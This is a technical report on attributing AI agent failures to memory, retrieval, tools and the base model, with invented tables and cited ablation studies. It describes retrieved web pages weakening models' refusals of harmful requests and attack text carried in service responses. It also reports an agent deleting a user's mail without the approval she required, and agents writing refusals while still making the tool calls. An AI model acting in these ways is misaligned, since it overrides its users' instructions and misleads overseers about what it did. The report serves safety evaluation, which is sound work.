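# Attributing AI agent failures to memory, tools, retrieval and the base model

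## What an agent is made of and what attributing a failure means

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, together with the memory, retrieval, tools and control code it runs with. Agents answer mail, keep calendars and write software, and some of their failures cause harm, such as sending a client's address to a stranger or deleting the wrong files. Failure attribution means trying to work out how much each part of the agent contributes to such failures. Many of its ideas come from epidemiology and the statistics of causation, where the similar problem is how much of a disease to attribute to an exposure.

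In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) found that many failures that appear to come from the language model originate elsewhere in the system. The study drew on 164 scholarly works, 100 practitioner records and other material.

### The parts, followed through one task

A tenant might write to an assistant at a company that manages rented flats to ask when the plumber is coming and whether her deposit covers the repair.

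The control code gives the base model, which is the language model itself, her email and the office's standing instructions. Retrieval searches the company's documents and adds her lease. Memory adds notes that the assistant saved during earlier tasks, such as that she prefers email to the telephone or that the man upstairs owes two months' rent. Tools let the assistant act, for instance by checking the plumber's calendar or sending a message. The base model takes in all this text and produces either a reply or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the control code runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that without this loop, a model answers one prompt and stops, and it keeps nothing between calls.

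Memory and retrieval both bring stored text to the model. In this report, memory holds notes the agent wrote, and retrieval searches documents that other people wrote. Many memory systems also search their notes, so anyone who measures the two separately has to say how they distinguish them.

The scaffold is everything in an agent except the base model. Hugging Face uses "scaffolding" more narrowly, for the instructions, tool descriptions and the like, and "harness" for the code that runs the loop, but notes that many people use "harness" for everything except the model. The United Nations University report *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) treats the harness as the surrounding scaffold, so the two words often mean the same thing. A component is any part of the agent that an engineer can remove, replace or alter on its own.

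Each part can fail in its own way. The base model can be given the right lease and misread the deposit clause. Retrieval can run without error and return last year's lease. A tool can send the reply to everyone on the thread. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu et al., 2026) reports three recurring memory failures in office assistants: information from one conversation surfaces in another, an old fact overrides a correction, or a summary merges separate facts into a new claim. In one case, the memory had condensed two employees' severance payments, £15,000 and £25,000, into a range. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000.

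Control code can fail too. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent built on the OpenClaw platform to suggest what to delete from her inbox and to do nothing until she approved. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reported that this arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was far larger and triggered compaction, in which the control code condenses earlier text so that the rest will fit in the model's context window. According to Yue, "it lost my original instruction" during that step (quoted in Willison, 2026). The agent then began deleting her mail.

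An engineer cannot simply remove some parts of an agent. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) lists four that an agent needs: the loop, an interface to tools, management of what text the model sees, and controls such as limits and checks. It treats memory as an optional refinement. The base model is also indispensable, so an engineer can only swap it for another. Read strictly, de Macedo's definition excludes an assistant without tools, but such an assistant can still read the tenant's email and draft an answer, which is enough for a comparison.

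There is also more than one way to divide an agent into parts. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the scaffold into six runtime parts: observation, context, control, action, state, and verification with governance. Any attribution depends on the division its makers chose, and a fault in a part they did not list will be attributed to another part.

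### Failure rates and an invented test

A failure is an outcome that meets a criterion the testers wrote down beforehand. For the letting office, a failure occurs when the assistant discloses private data to someone with no right to it. The failure rate is the share of tasks on which that happens, and "risk" will mean only this rate. It doesn't account for severity, so a leaked telephone number counts as much as a leaked bank statement. The notation v(S) means the failure rate when exactly the components in the set S are on.

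Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, filled in a complete table of this kind for a real agent. Liu ran all 32 on-and-off combinations of five components: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection (a prompt to evaluate each step). Liu scored the quality of the answers instead of counting failures.

The figures below are invented and simplified. Engineers switch memory (M), retrieval (R) and tools (T) on or off individually and test the office assistant on 1,000 tasks in each setting. The base model, instructions and loop stay the same.

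| Components on | Notation | Failures in 1,000 tasks | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | v(∅) | 20 | 2% |
| Memory | v(M) | 40 | 4% |
| Retrieval | v(R) | 30 | 3% |
| Tools | v(T) | 30 | 3% |
| Memory and retrieval | v(MR) | 60 | 6% |
| Memory and tools | v(MT) | 140 | 14% |
| Retrieval and tools | v(RT) | 50 | 5% |
| Memory, retrieval and tools | v(MRT) | 200 | 20% |

With both memory and tools, the rate is 14%, but it would be 5% if their effects simply added up (2 points for the bare model, 2 more for memory and 1 more for tools). Without tools, the assistant replies only to the person who asked, and most of the notes it retrieves from memory are about that person. With tools but no memory, it can write to plumbers, neighbours and contractors, but it has little to reveal beyond what is in the current email. With both, it has private facts about many tenants and can send them to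 many people. For example, a message asking the plumber to also visit the flat upstairs may mention that the man there is behind on his rent.

Retrieval has a similar but smaller effect. It adds 1 point to the bare model and 6 points to an assistant that already has memory and tools, because the documents it finds contain more private facts that the assistant can now pass on.

Attributing failures to a component from a 20% failure rate requires another rate to compare it with. That rate comes from a counterfactual baseline, a version of the agent that differs in one stated respect. Al-Tawaha and colleagues used a baseline called NullMemory, which has the same base model and generation settings but no stored context. For memory in the office assistant, the corresponding baseline is the agent with only retrieval and tools on, which fails on 5% of tasks.

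The engineers could instead have compared the full agent with one whose memory holds notes only on the tenant who is writing, and they would probably have found a smaller difference. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) makes the general point that asking what would have happened otherwise has no definite answer until somebody specifies the alternative. Its example is Ann, who took two aspirins for a headache. If she hadn't taken two, she might have taken none, or three, or gone to bed with a wet towel round her head.

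A component can also reduce risk. *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026) describes an agent working in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, and counts the tasks on which the agent made at least three observations whose results it already had. There were 14 such tasks with memory and 48 when the memory was hidden from the model.

### Present in the failed runs, or responsible for them

In the full office assistant, memory was on in all 200 failed runs and all 800 successful ones, so a developer can't use the number of failed runs with memory on to determine whether memory caused the failures.

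Counting only the runs in which the assistant opened its notes is better, but still not enough. Suppose it opens them mostly in long-running disputes. Disputes involve more people and more private facts, so those runs would leak more often even if the notes were harmless. This is confounding, which Dawid and Musio (2021) explain in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* with a doctor who gives one of two treatments mainly to sicker patients. That treatment will look worse even if the two are equally good. Switching memory off on the same kind of tasks avoids this problem because the engineer then determines which runs have memory, regardless of how difficult the task is.

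Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, examined 9,199 runs from ActBench, a collection of agent safety tests, in which an attack succeeded. Responses from outside services carried the malicious text in 84.9% of these runs. That share does not by itself show that the channel is more dangerous, because the builders of the tests had used it in 225 of the 266 task pairs that could be labelled, or 84.6%. After adjustment for the type of behaviour and of attack, the odds ratio was 1.15 with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, where 1 means no difference, so the data could not show whether service responses were more dangerous.

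A rise in failures over time does not by itself show that memory caused them. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email agent through 1,867 messages from one Enron mailbox, covering the period when the company approached collapse. Violations accumulated as the agent's memory grew, but they also accumulated for an agent without memory, because the emails became more frequent and more sensitive. Only the difference in violations between the two agents is evidence of memory's effect.

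### Three questions that sound alike

"Was it the memory?" can mean at least three things, and evidence that settles one of them may leave the others open.

Attributing a failure to memory can mean estimating how much risk memory adds across many tasks. In the table, the rate for the full assistant is 20% with memory and 5% without. This difference holds for that agent on that kind of work. In Liu's experiment, adding reflection to tool use lowered a small model's score on a question-answering test by 0.072 and raised a larger model's score by the same amount. Each figure came from a single run, so the equal size of the two changes means little, but a component's effect can evidently change with the base model.

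It can also mean asking whether memory caused one particular leak. Dawid and Musio call this kind of question "causes of effects" and the general kind "effects of causes", and they illustrate the difference with a lawsuit. More than three thousand women sued Pfizer, claiming that its drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. They had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes and, separately, that it had caused theirs. The court was prepared to consider the general claim only for the highest dose, and it found that the individual claims in the two test cases could not be established.

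Good data on groups may still leave the individual case open. Dawid and colleagues imagine a large randomised trial in which 30% of people with headaches recover with aspirin and 12% recover without it. Ann took aspirin and recovered. Of 100 people like her, 30 recover with aspirin, and at most 12 of those would have recovered anyway, so at least 18 of the 30, or 60%, recovered because of the drug. But the 12 who recover without aspirin might all be people whose headaches would have persisted if they had taken it. None of them would then be among the 30, and all 30 would have recovered because of the drug. The trial therefore puts the probability that aspirin cured Ann between 60% and 100%, and more participants would not narrow the range.

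Engineers have an advantage over doctors here because they can often restore a recorded run at a chosen step and let it continue with one thing changed. This technique is called replay. Without it, even the person best placed to explain an incident can be unsure what caused it. Yue blamed compaction for the loss of her inbox. She had also deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files beforehand, and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her saying that she might have missed one and had not worked that part out.

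Finally, attributing a failure can mean finding the change that would prevent the most failures. Developers usually want this in the end, and it does not follow from the other two meanings. Removing memory would cut the office assistant's failure rate from 20% to 5%, but the assistant would then forget every tenant between one email and the next. Requiring a clerk to approve any message to a third party might prevent nearly as many failures while leaving the assistant more useful, but no row of the table includes such a rule.

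The place where a failure appears may also be the wrong place to repair. *DAAF* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a retrieval step that runs correctly on stale knowledge selected by an earlier rule. A developer could replace the document, change the rule or rewrite the instruction, but each of these would affect other requests too. In the paper's tests on a simulated telecom help desk, 11.36% of such replacements affected the outcome when made alone, compared with 31.02% when combined with others. A developer who tested only one repair at a time would therefore have dismissed many that matter in combination.

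A repair may work only for some agents. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, took failed runs of a small model in a simulated household and looked for the single change of action that would most improve its chance of success. Choosing the repair based on how a larger model finished the task, rather than how the small one did, lowered the small model's success probability by 0.25. In one run, going to the fridge was the best repair for both models, but at the first step for the small model and at step 20 for the larger one. Both models were completing the same failed run, so its history alone could not determine the best repair.

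### Eighteen points to share

The office assistant fails on 2% of tasks with memory, retrieval and tools turned off, and on 20% with all three turned on. The 2% comes from the base model and the minimal scaffold, which were always running. Nothing else changed, so it seems the other 18 percentage points must be divided among the three components.

Measuring each component by removing it alone can count the same effect more than once. Removing memory from the full agent lowers the rate by 15 points, and removing tools instead lowers it by 14. These effects already add up to 29 points before retrieval is included. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a failure needs two faults at once. Each fault then looks fully responsible, so the same failure is counted twice.

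This is acceptable for statements about causes. Dawid and colleagues imagine a man with lung cancer who smoked for twenty years and lived beside a busy road. Smoking may have caused his cancer, and so may the air pollution, and the two probabilities can properly sum to more than 1. But when 18 points are divided among components, the shares must sum to 18. The Shapley value, which averages a component's effect over every order in which the components could be added, produces such shares, but it needs a rule for splitting the effects that components produce only jointly. Memory, retrieval and tools add 2, 1 and 1 points when each is added alone to the bare model. The remaining 14 points appear only when components run together, and nothing in the table determines how to divide them.

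## Choosing the failure measure and the baseline

Before filling in their table, the engineers at the letting office had to choose what to compare the full assistant with and what to count as a failure. Either choice can change how much of the risk they attribute to memory. Memory adds 15 percentage points to the failure rate when the baseline is an assistant with no memory. If the baseline were instead an assistant that remembers only the tenant who is writing, and that version failed on 12% of tasks, memory would add only 8 points.

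The gap can be much wider. *AGORA* (2026) describes a method for shortening the history that an agent carries from step to step. A scorer rates earlier steps to decide which ones to keep, and a separate rule always keeps the last two. Removing the scorer lowered the agent's average score by only 0.031, because the agent still had its last two steps and they were mostly enough. Replacing the scorer's ratings with random ones lowered the average by 0.344, about eleven times as much. The smaller drop helps a developer decide whether to build a scorer, while the larger one shows how much harm a broken scorer could do.

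### Kinds of baseline

Five kinds of baseline are common. The table applies each of them to the office assistant's retrieval.

| Baseline | What the engineers do | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Stop the assistant from searching the company's documents | The effect of having retrieval at all |
| Inert filler | Return an unrelated text of the same length | The effect of what the documents contain, apart from the effect of a longer prompt |
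| Ordinary alternative | Return a short summary of each document | The effect of choosing this design over another that the office might use |
| Corruption | Return last year's lease | How far the assistant depends on retrieval being right |
| Repair | Have a clerk pick the right document by hand | How many failures better retrieval could prevent |

Researchers often call the clerk in the last row an oracle, a source that always gives the right answer. Al-Tawaha and colleagues used a removal baseline, in which the agent has no memory. Filler matters because a longer prompt can change a model's behaviour whatever the extra text contains. Liu ran a length-matched control to rule out prompt length as the explanation.

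### When removal takes away too much

Removing a component often changes more than one thing, even though it looks like the simplest baseline. In *SHARP*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) switched off parts of four agents to see which parts the agents could do without, and they had to decide what "off" meant for each kind of part. Switching off a search tool meant deleting the tool and its instructions. Switching off a mechanism that summarises the agent's history meant keeping the whole history, so the agent had more text to read.

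One of their agents, PaperQA2, answers questions from scientific papers and uses a completion tool to submit its answer and stop. Without that tool, it could still write an answer but couldn't finish normally. In one run that Gao and colleagues inspected, it kept searching and rewriting its answer until it ran out of steps. A tester who counted unsubmitted answers as wrong would conclude that the completion tool makes the agent better at science. Some of Liu's configurations without tool use scored at or near zero, perhaps partly because of a similar problem with how the agent had to give its answer.

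The version with everything off also differs from agent to agent. With all its optional parts removed, PaperQA2 is a single call to the base model with no tools. A customer service agent in the same study kept its booking or shop tools and its policy document, because Gao and colleagues had not listed these as removable. Values of v(∅) are therefore not comparable between agents. Even for a single agent, v(∅) can be a misleading baseline. OpenHands, a general-purpose agent, answered 29.44% of a set of test questions correctly with all 27 of its optional parts, 35.00% with 24 of them removed, and 14.44% with all of them removed. Testing only the two extremes would have shown that the 27 parts together added 15 points, but not that most of them were useless or harmful for these questions.

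Removing a component also changes what the remaining ones receive. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) gives a limit on how much this can matter in a team of agents when one agent's action is replaced by a null action:

|B| ≤ osc(V) × TV

B is the change in expected reward from altering what a later agent observes. V is the reward the team can expect given that observation, and osc(V) is the gap between its highest and lowest values. TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0, when the later agent's observations are distributed as before, to 1, when none of them could have occurred before. If expected reward ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 and the distance is 0.5, the change is at most 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. B is zero for an agent whose messages never reach the later one. The actual change can be smaller than the formula's upper limit, since a later agent may do equally well with very different inputs.

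### Repairing a component by hand

Engineers compared systems with repaired versions of themselves before today's agents existed. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) studied a system that captioned photographs. One component listed words that seemed to fit the picture, a language model turned them into 500 possible captions, and a reranker chose the best. Nushi and colleagues paid crowdworkers to correct one component's output, fed the correction back into the system and ran the rest as usual. Other workers then rated the captions for 1,000 images.

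| Component repaired | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Word detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

Repairing the reranker helped more than repairing the word detector, which the designers had expected to matter most, because a good choice at the last step could make up for earlier mistakes. But the gain from a repair measures how much improving a component could help the system, not how much the component already contributes. A component that already works perfectly gains nothing from repair, however badly the system would fail without it. The repair also has to be one that somebody could eventually build, and the crowdworkers' corrections may have been better than any software of the time could make.

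Some repairs made the captions worse. When workers corrected only the list of activities in the picture, the share of satisfactory captions fell slightly, to 57.1%. In one case they removed a wrong word, "computer", from the list for a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. The language model treated a bear in glasses as unlikely and produced a caption about a person instead. A tester who attributed failures by counting each component's mistakes would have counted the wrong word against the detector, although correcting it made the caption worse.

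### One component against several baselines

In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) compared several ways of giving a model the same web page. Their framework, AgentREVEAL, measures how retrieved pages affect compliance with harmful requests. They took 320 such requests from an existing test collection and found up to five real pages for each, ranging from pages that argue against the request to pages that help with it. GPT-4o scored every answer from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The averages below cover eight open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

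| Condition | What happens | Mean harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No page | The model receives only the request | 1.80 |
| Pasted | The prompt contains the page and the request | 2.47 |
| By tool | The model receives the request with a web address, fetches the page and answers | 2.66 |
| Separated | The model fetches the page first and receives the request in the next turn | 2.44 |

Fetching a page by tool adds 0.86 points compared with no page, 0.19 compared with pasting it, and 0.22 compared with fetching it before the request arrives. Pasting the page therefore accounts for 0.67 of the 0.86. A developer deciding whether to give a model web pages needs the 0.86 figure, but if the model must have the page and the only choice is how to deliver it, the 0.19 and 0.22 figures apply.

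The two conditions with a tool also included extra instructions, such as to call the tool first and to be direct, which may account for part of the 0.19. The comparison with the separated version avoids this problem, but that version has an additional turn, which might simply give the model another chance to refuse. To check, Nawal and colleagues put a harmless greeting before the ordinary tool request. On six models, this lowered harmfulness by 0.10, about a third of the reduction from separation in the same test.

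They summarise the results in an additive formula for the increase over the no-page baseline:

ΔH = α + βB + γs

B is 1 when the model fetches the page in response to the harmful request itself, and 0 otherwise. The page's stance, s, runs from 0 for the most opposed pages to 1 for the most helpful. The coefficient β is the 0.22 just described. For γ, they subtracted the average for the most opposed pages (2.25) from the average for the most helpful ones (2.91), both fetched by tool, which gives 0.66. α is the effect of a relevant but opposed page fetched separately. If the formula holds, the other averages imply that α is about 0.23.

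Since B is 0 for both pasted and separated pages, the formula gives them the same score, and the measured averages are close, at 2.47 and 2.44. The formula is less accurate on stance. For pages one level above the most opposed, it gives about 2.42 when the model fetches them by tool, but the measured average was 2.73. β also changes with the subject of the page. With pages unrelated to the request, the gap between fetching by tool and fetching separately shrank from 0.22 to 0.12. The coefficients summarize particular comparisons, so a developer should not assume they hold for other pages.

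### What "retrieval caused it" means

Even pages that warned against the requested behaviour made the models more compliant. The average score was 2.25 with the most opposed pages, which included safety warnings and counterarguments, and 1.80 with no page. Scores rose for seven of the eight models, but the increase was statistically clear for only five. Scores also rose for six commercial models, all released before 2026, when copyright requests were excluded, though three of them rose by less than a tenth of a point.

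Most of the harmful material in these answers did not come from the pages. For two of the models, Nawal and colleagues examined the cases in which a warning page had raised the score (26 for one model and 28 for the other). When the judge scored the pages as if they were answers, the pages averaged 2.35 and 1.93, compared with 4.15 and 4.29 for the models' answers. About nine in ten three-word sequences in the answers did not appear on the page. With a warning page, the larger model also scored higher on requests that it could fulfil from its own knowledge when its tendency to refuse was disabled (4.15, compared with 2.25 for the rest).

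The warning page seems to have weakened the refusal. For 50 cases of this kind, Nawal and colleagues measured the probability that the smaller model's answer would begin with a word typical of refusals. It was 0.83 with no page and 0.18 with the warning page. Replacing the warning page's harmful-topic words with neutral ones raised it to 0.65, and an unrelated page of the same length, fetched by the same tool, gave 0.77. The sizes of these changes are not typical, because the researchers chose cases in which the warning page had already had an effect. But the unrelated page serves as a control for the length of the text and the act of fetching, and its result suggests that neither was the main cause. The full test supports this, since unrelated pages fetched by tool gave an average score of 1.72, slightly below the score with no page.

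Retrieval caused the increase in the sense that the models would have complied less without the page, but the page did not supply the harmful content. The increase needed both a page on the right topic and a base model that already knew how to answer. The whole increase appears as an effect of retrieval because the experiment changed the page and kept the model. If it had kept the page and swapped in a model without that knowledge, much of the same harm could have appeared as an effect of the base model.

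The distinction affects which repair a developer would try. One who believed that the pages supplied the harm would try to filter them, but Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, flagged only 18.8% of the most opposed pages and 39.4% of the most helpful ones. Summarising each page helped somewhat. On six models, full pages raised harmfulness by 0.92 points over no page, and summaries raised it by 0.58. Compared with a summary, an ordinary alternative, the full page therefore accounted for only 0.34 points.

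### A baseline that lacks the agent as well

An earlier study, *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), used a cruder baseline. It compared five language models on their own with agents built on the same models that could search Wikipedia or the web. GPT-4o-mini refused 96% of one set of unsafe prompts on its own and 85% as a Wikipedia agent. On a set of harmful web tasks, a small Llama model's refusal rate fell from 82% on its own to 65% as an agent.

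Yu and colleagues then varied the retrieval. A single document produced most of the decline, and more documents or repeated searches added little. Better searching also made little difference. It raised the share of relevant documents found in a separate retrieval test from 16.8% to 49.7%, but the agent remained less safe than the plain model. They concluded that the mere presence of retrieved content is the main cause of the decline.

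Their baseline cannot quite support that, because moving from the plain model to an agent with one document also adds the agent framework and its instructions to search, fetch and summarise. Yu and colleagues suggest that such instructions may push a model towards completing the task and away from judging whether it should. When they added safety wording to the Llama agent's instructions, its refusal rate rose from 65% to 75%, which suggests that instructions account for some of the effect. An agent with the same framework and a search tool that returned nothing would have been a better baseline for retrieval.

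AgentREVEAL fills part of this gap. Pasted pages raised harmfulness even without tool instructions, so the framework can't fully explain the increase. Neither can the presence of a page, because unrelated pages did not raise harmfulness.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

The same runs can give very different failure rates depending on which outputs the testers score. In a follow-up, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven models harmful requests with a web address and counted harmful answers in two ways. One count included only answers that followed a tool call. The other included every answer:

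P(harm) = P(call) × P(harm given a call) + P(no call) × P(harm given no call)

Mistral-7B called the tool on only 7.8% of requests, and all of those answers were harmful. Its harm rate was therefore 7.8% by the narrower count, the lowest of the seven. It usually answered from its own knowledge instead, and 64.5% of those answers were also harmful, so its rate was 67.2% by the full count, the third highest. If a developer used only the narrower count to test a safeguard that discourages tool calls, the safeguard would look excellent even if the model gave the same harmful answers without the tool.

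An agent's reply can also misrepresent what it did. Nawal and colleagues found a written refusal alongside 33.6% of the tool calls the models made on harmful requests. The tool in their experiment only read a page, so the calls did no harm. But if the office assistant sent a tenant's bank details to a plumber and then wrote that it could not share private information, a scorer that checked only the final reply would record a success.

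Once testers have decided which outputs to score, they can use a model, a rule or a search for marked strings.

A model judge can recognise a disclosure however the agent words it. In the follow-up, GPT-4o and a human annotator agreed on whether an output was harmful in 86% of 400 cases. Two human annotators in the AgentREVEAL study agreed 87% of the time on raw scores, so much of the disagreement between GPT-4o and the annotator may come from cases that people also find hard. Judges will also score outputs that are not answers. In AgentREVEAL's tool condition, 47% of one Llama model's final outputs were further tool requests, and GPT-4o scored those too.

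Rules are cheaper and give the same result every time. They suit tasks with one right answer, such as arithmetic, but can fail to measure what people care about. Nushi and colleagues also scored their captions with BLEU-4, which checks for four-word sequences shared with human-written captions. Repairing the word detector raised the share of captions that human raters found satisfactory from 57.8% to 68.0%, but the BLEU-4 score rose only from 0.294 to 0.295. If BLEU-4 had been the only measure, the detector's faults would have seemed to explain almost none of the system's failures.

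To detect leaks, testers can plant marked strings, such as an invented telephone number in a neighbour's record, and search every outgoing message for them. A match almost certainly means a leak, but the search misses paraphrases. A search for the two real severance payments would have missed the £20,000 promise that Al-Tawaha and colleagues reported.

Where the testers put the strings matters even more for attribution. If they plant them only in memory, an assistant without memory cannot reveal them. Its failure rate will be zero by construction, and the testers will attribute every failure to memory. But the office assistant without memory fails on 5% of tasks, using private facts from documents and the current email. To catch those failures, the engineers would have to plant strings in the documents and emails too.

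### How scoring errors change the shares

Suppose that a judge misses a fraction m of real failures and wrongly flags a fraction f of harmless runs. If the true failure rate is p, the measured rate is

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

Suppose the office assistant's judge misses 10% of leaks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless runs. The measured leak rate is then 22% instead of 20% for the full assistant, and 9.25% instead of 5% without memory. The difference falls from 15 points to 12.75, because a miss rate m and false-alarm rate f that are the same in both settings multiply it by 1 − m − f, here 0.85. The share of failures that would disappear without memory falls proportionally more, from 75% to 58%, because the false alarms also raise the full assistant's measured rate, by which the difference is divided.

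Errors that differ between the settings are worse, because they can create an effect where none exists. Nawal and colleagues tried Llama Guard as a filter on the models' answers and reported a false-positive rate of 7–9% with no page and 21–25% when the model used a tool to fetch a page. Suppose a scorer missed no real failures but wrongly flagged 8% of harmless runs without memory and 23% with it. If the true failure rate were 5% in both settings, the measured rates would be 12.6% without memory and 26.9% with it. Memory would appear to raise the failure rate by more than 14 points even though it had no effect.

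An overall agreement figure can hide this problem, since a judge may agree with people 86% of the time overall and still do much worse in one setting. The engineers would need to hand-label a sample of runs from each setting they compare, without knowing which setting a run came from, and estimate m and f separately for each setting.

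## Running the agent with and without one component

An ablation is an experiment that removes or disables a component to see what changes. In a paired ablation, the agent attempts the same tasks with and without the component. The engineers at the letting office could run the same 1,000 emails through the full assistant and through a version without memory, then subtract one failure rate from the other. Both versions handle the same tenants, so the difference can't come from one version getting more difficult tenants.

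### Changing only one thing

Both versions of the agent need the same base model, instructions, generation settings and step limit, and every run has to start from the same state. If the first run books a plumber for Tuesday, the engineers must restore the calendar before the second run.

The tasks must also be ones where the component can affect the result. In *MemDev-Bench*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested memory systems for programming agents on tasks from public software projects. They first ran the agent without memory on 344 tasks. With open web access it solved 93%, often because it found the published fix online. After they blocked access to those fixes it solved 73%, which left more room for memory to help or harm.

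The switch that turns a component on or off is worth checking. Renor (2026), in *One Run Is Not Enough*, tested whether a small programming agent does better if the control code reminds it of its last finding after compaction. In trial runs, a wrong file path made the memory unavailable and the agents wrote no notes of their own, so the "memory" version would have run with an empty memory. Renor also compared 33 requests that the version without memory sent to the model before and after the memory code was added. They were identical apart from random identifiers.

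Adding a component can cause other, unavoidable changes. Renor's memory feature added about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to every request, so conversations reached their length limit sooner. On one group of 16 tasks, compactions rose from 23 to 45. So the comparison measured the combined effect of the reminder and the space it took up, which is what a developer needs to know when deciding whether to install the feature.

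### Repeating the runs

Two runs of the same agent on the same task can end differently, because the model chooses its words partly at random and an early difference changes what it reads afterwards. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) combined three models with two scaffolds and ran each combination ten times on 500 programming tasks, at two settings of the model's randomness. Across the ten runs, the success rate of the same agent varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Turning the randomness setting to zero did not remove the variation. Jarmak describes a task on which one configuration seemed to score 0.300 higher than another, but in repeated runs both scored 0.800 every time.

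Running the baseline twice shows how much results vary by chance. Renor ran the version without memory twice on 48 tasks, and 9 of them changed outcome. In the main test, the agent solved 29 of these tasks with the reminder and 25 without it, a gain of 8.3 points. On 50 new tasks, it solved 18 with the reminder and 23 without. Over all 98 tasks, the difference was −1.0 point, with a 95% interval from −8.3 to +6.3. Testing only the first 48 tasks could have led a developer to report an improvement that the full set does not support.

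The number of runs needed depends on the agent and the size of the effect. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran 432 configurations of a scientific agent five times each on four tasks. In 42% of cases, the agent finished in some of the five runs but not in others. They estimate that five runs are enough, on average, to tell configurations apart by score, although the interval for any single configuration remains wide.

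Extra runs reduce the noise on the tasks the engineers chose, but they do not make those tasks more representative. Running a hundred emails ten times each still tests the agent on only a hundred emails. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026), a study of agents that fix Python bugs, therefore groups repeated runs by task when it computes intervals. It also gives the agent without memory a second attempt, because some retries succeed by luck and memory has to improve on that success rate.

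### Counting the pairs that change

Suppose the engineers remove retrieval and sort their 1,000 pairs as follows. The totals match the rates of 20% with retrieval and 14% without it, but the split within them is a new assumption.

| | Fails without retrieval | Succeeds without retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails with retrieval** | 120 | 80 |
| **Succeeds with retrieval** | 20 | 780 |

Only the pairs that change carry information about the difference. If b tasks fail only with the component, c fail only without it, and n is the number of pairs, the difference and its approximate 95% interval are

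(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Here b is 80 and c is 20, which gives a difference of 6 points, plus or minus 1.9. If failures in the two versions were unrelated, about 172 tasks would fail only with retrieval and 112 only without it. The difference would still be 6 points, but the margin would be 3.3. Pairing narrows the interval only to the extent that the same tasks tend to fail in both versions.

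When few pairs change, an exact McNemar's test is safer than this formula. It assumes that the component made no difference, so each changed pair was equally likely to go either way, and gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) applies the test to models that look up facts in a database. After the researchers deleted the entry for each of 600 facts from one such database, 4 answers were right only with retrieval on and none only with it off. If retrieval made no difference, all four would go the same way one time in eight, so this result could easily be chance. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) compares two memory systems on 81 matched cases. One gave more unsafe results in 10 cases and the other in 7. A clear result would have needed a split of at least 13 to 4.

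All these calculations assume that the tasks are independent. They are not if the agent keeps writing to its memory during the test, because one bad entry can cause failures across many later tasks, as *AdMem* (2026) points out. Chen and colleagues avoided this by building a memory from earlier tasks, freezing it, and running each new task three times with the frozen copy.

### Testing memory as it grows

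Al-Tawaha and colleagues also froze memories to find out whether an agent becomes less safe as its memory fills up. They could not tell from the Enron mailbox, because violations also accumulated for the agent without memory. The agents with memory had more violations throughout, but even if the gap had widened, the cause could have been either their growing memories or later emails of a kind for which old notes are dangerous.

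They therefore kept the test emails the same and varied only the memory. They reset the agent, replayed the first 200 interactions to build its memory, and gave it 40 test emails, or probes. The memory was read-only during the test, so it could not store the probes. Then they started again with the first 400 interactions and the same 40 probes, and so on in steps of 200. They did this for Enron mailboxes and for two synthetic offices, a medical practice and a university registrar, each with about 4,000 interactions.

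Every probe was also run without memory, as the NullMemory baseline. A violation counted as memory-induced if a judge model flagged the response produced with memory but passed the one produced without it, and if the unsafe content could be traced to something the agent had retrieved from memory.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested eight memory designs. On the synthetic offices, designs that search widely through old material reached memory-induced rates of about 0.3 to 0.5. Short-term memory, which keeps only the most recent items, mostly stayed between 0.1 and 0.2 regardless of how long the history was. Rates on Enron were lower, at about 0.05 to 0.15, but the designs ranked similarly. Designs that often return summaries also tended to do worse than those that return the original text.

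These comparisons between designs are weaker evidence than the comparison with NullMemory. The designs differ in several ways, including how they search, what they forget and how much they summarise, so short-term memory's low rate can't be attributed to any single feature. The samples are also small. With 40 probes, a rate of 0.4 has a margin of error of about 0.15 either way, and repeating the same probes at the next checkpoint adds less information than 40 new ones would.

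Al-Tawaha and colleagues then checked whether the order of the interactions mattered. Most of the upward trend remained when they shuffled the interactions in blocks of 50. When they shuffled every interaction individually, several designs still grew riskier with a longer history, but the rate for MemTree, which organises notes in a tree of summaries, dropped substantially. They concluded that the amount of accumulated content matters most and that order matters for some designs.

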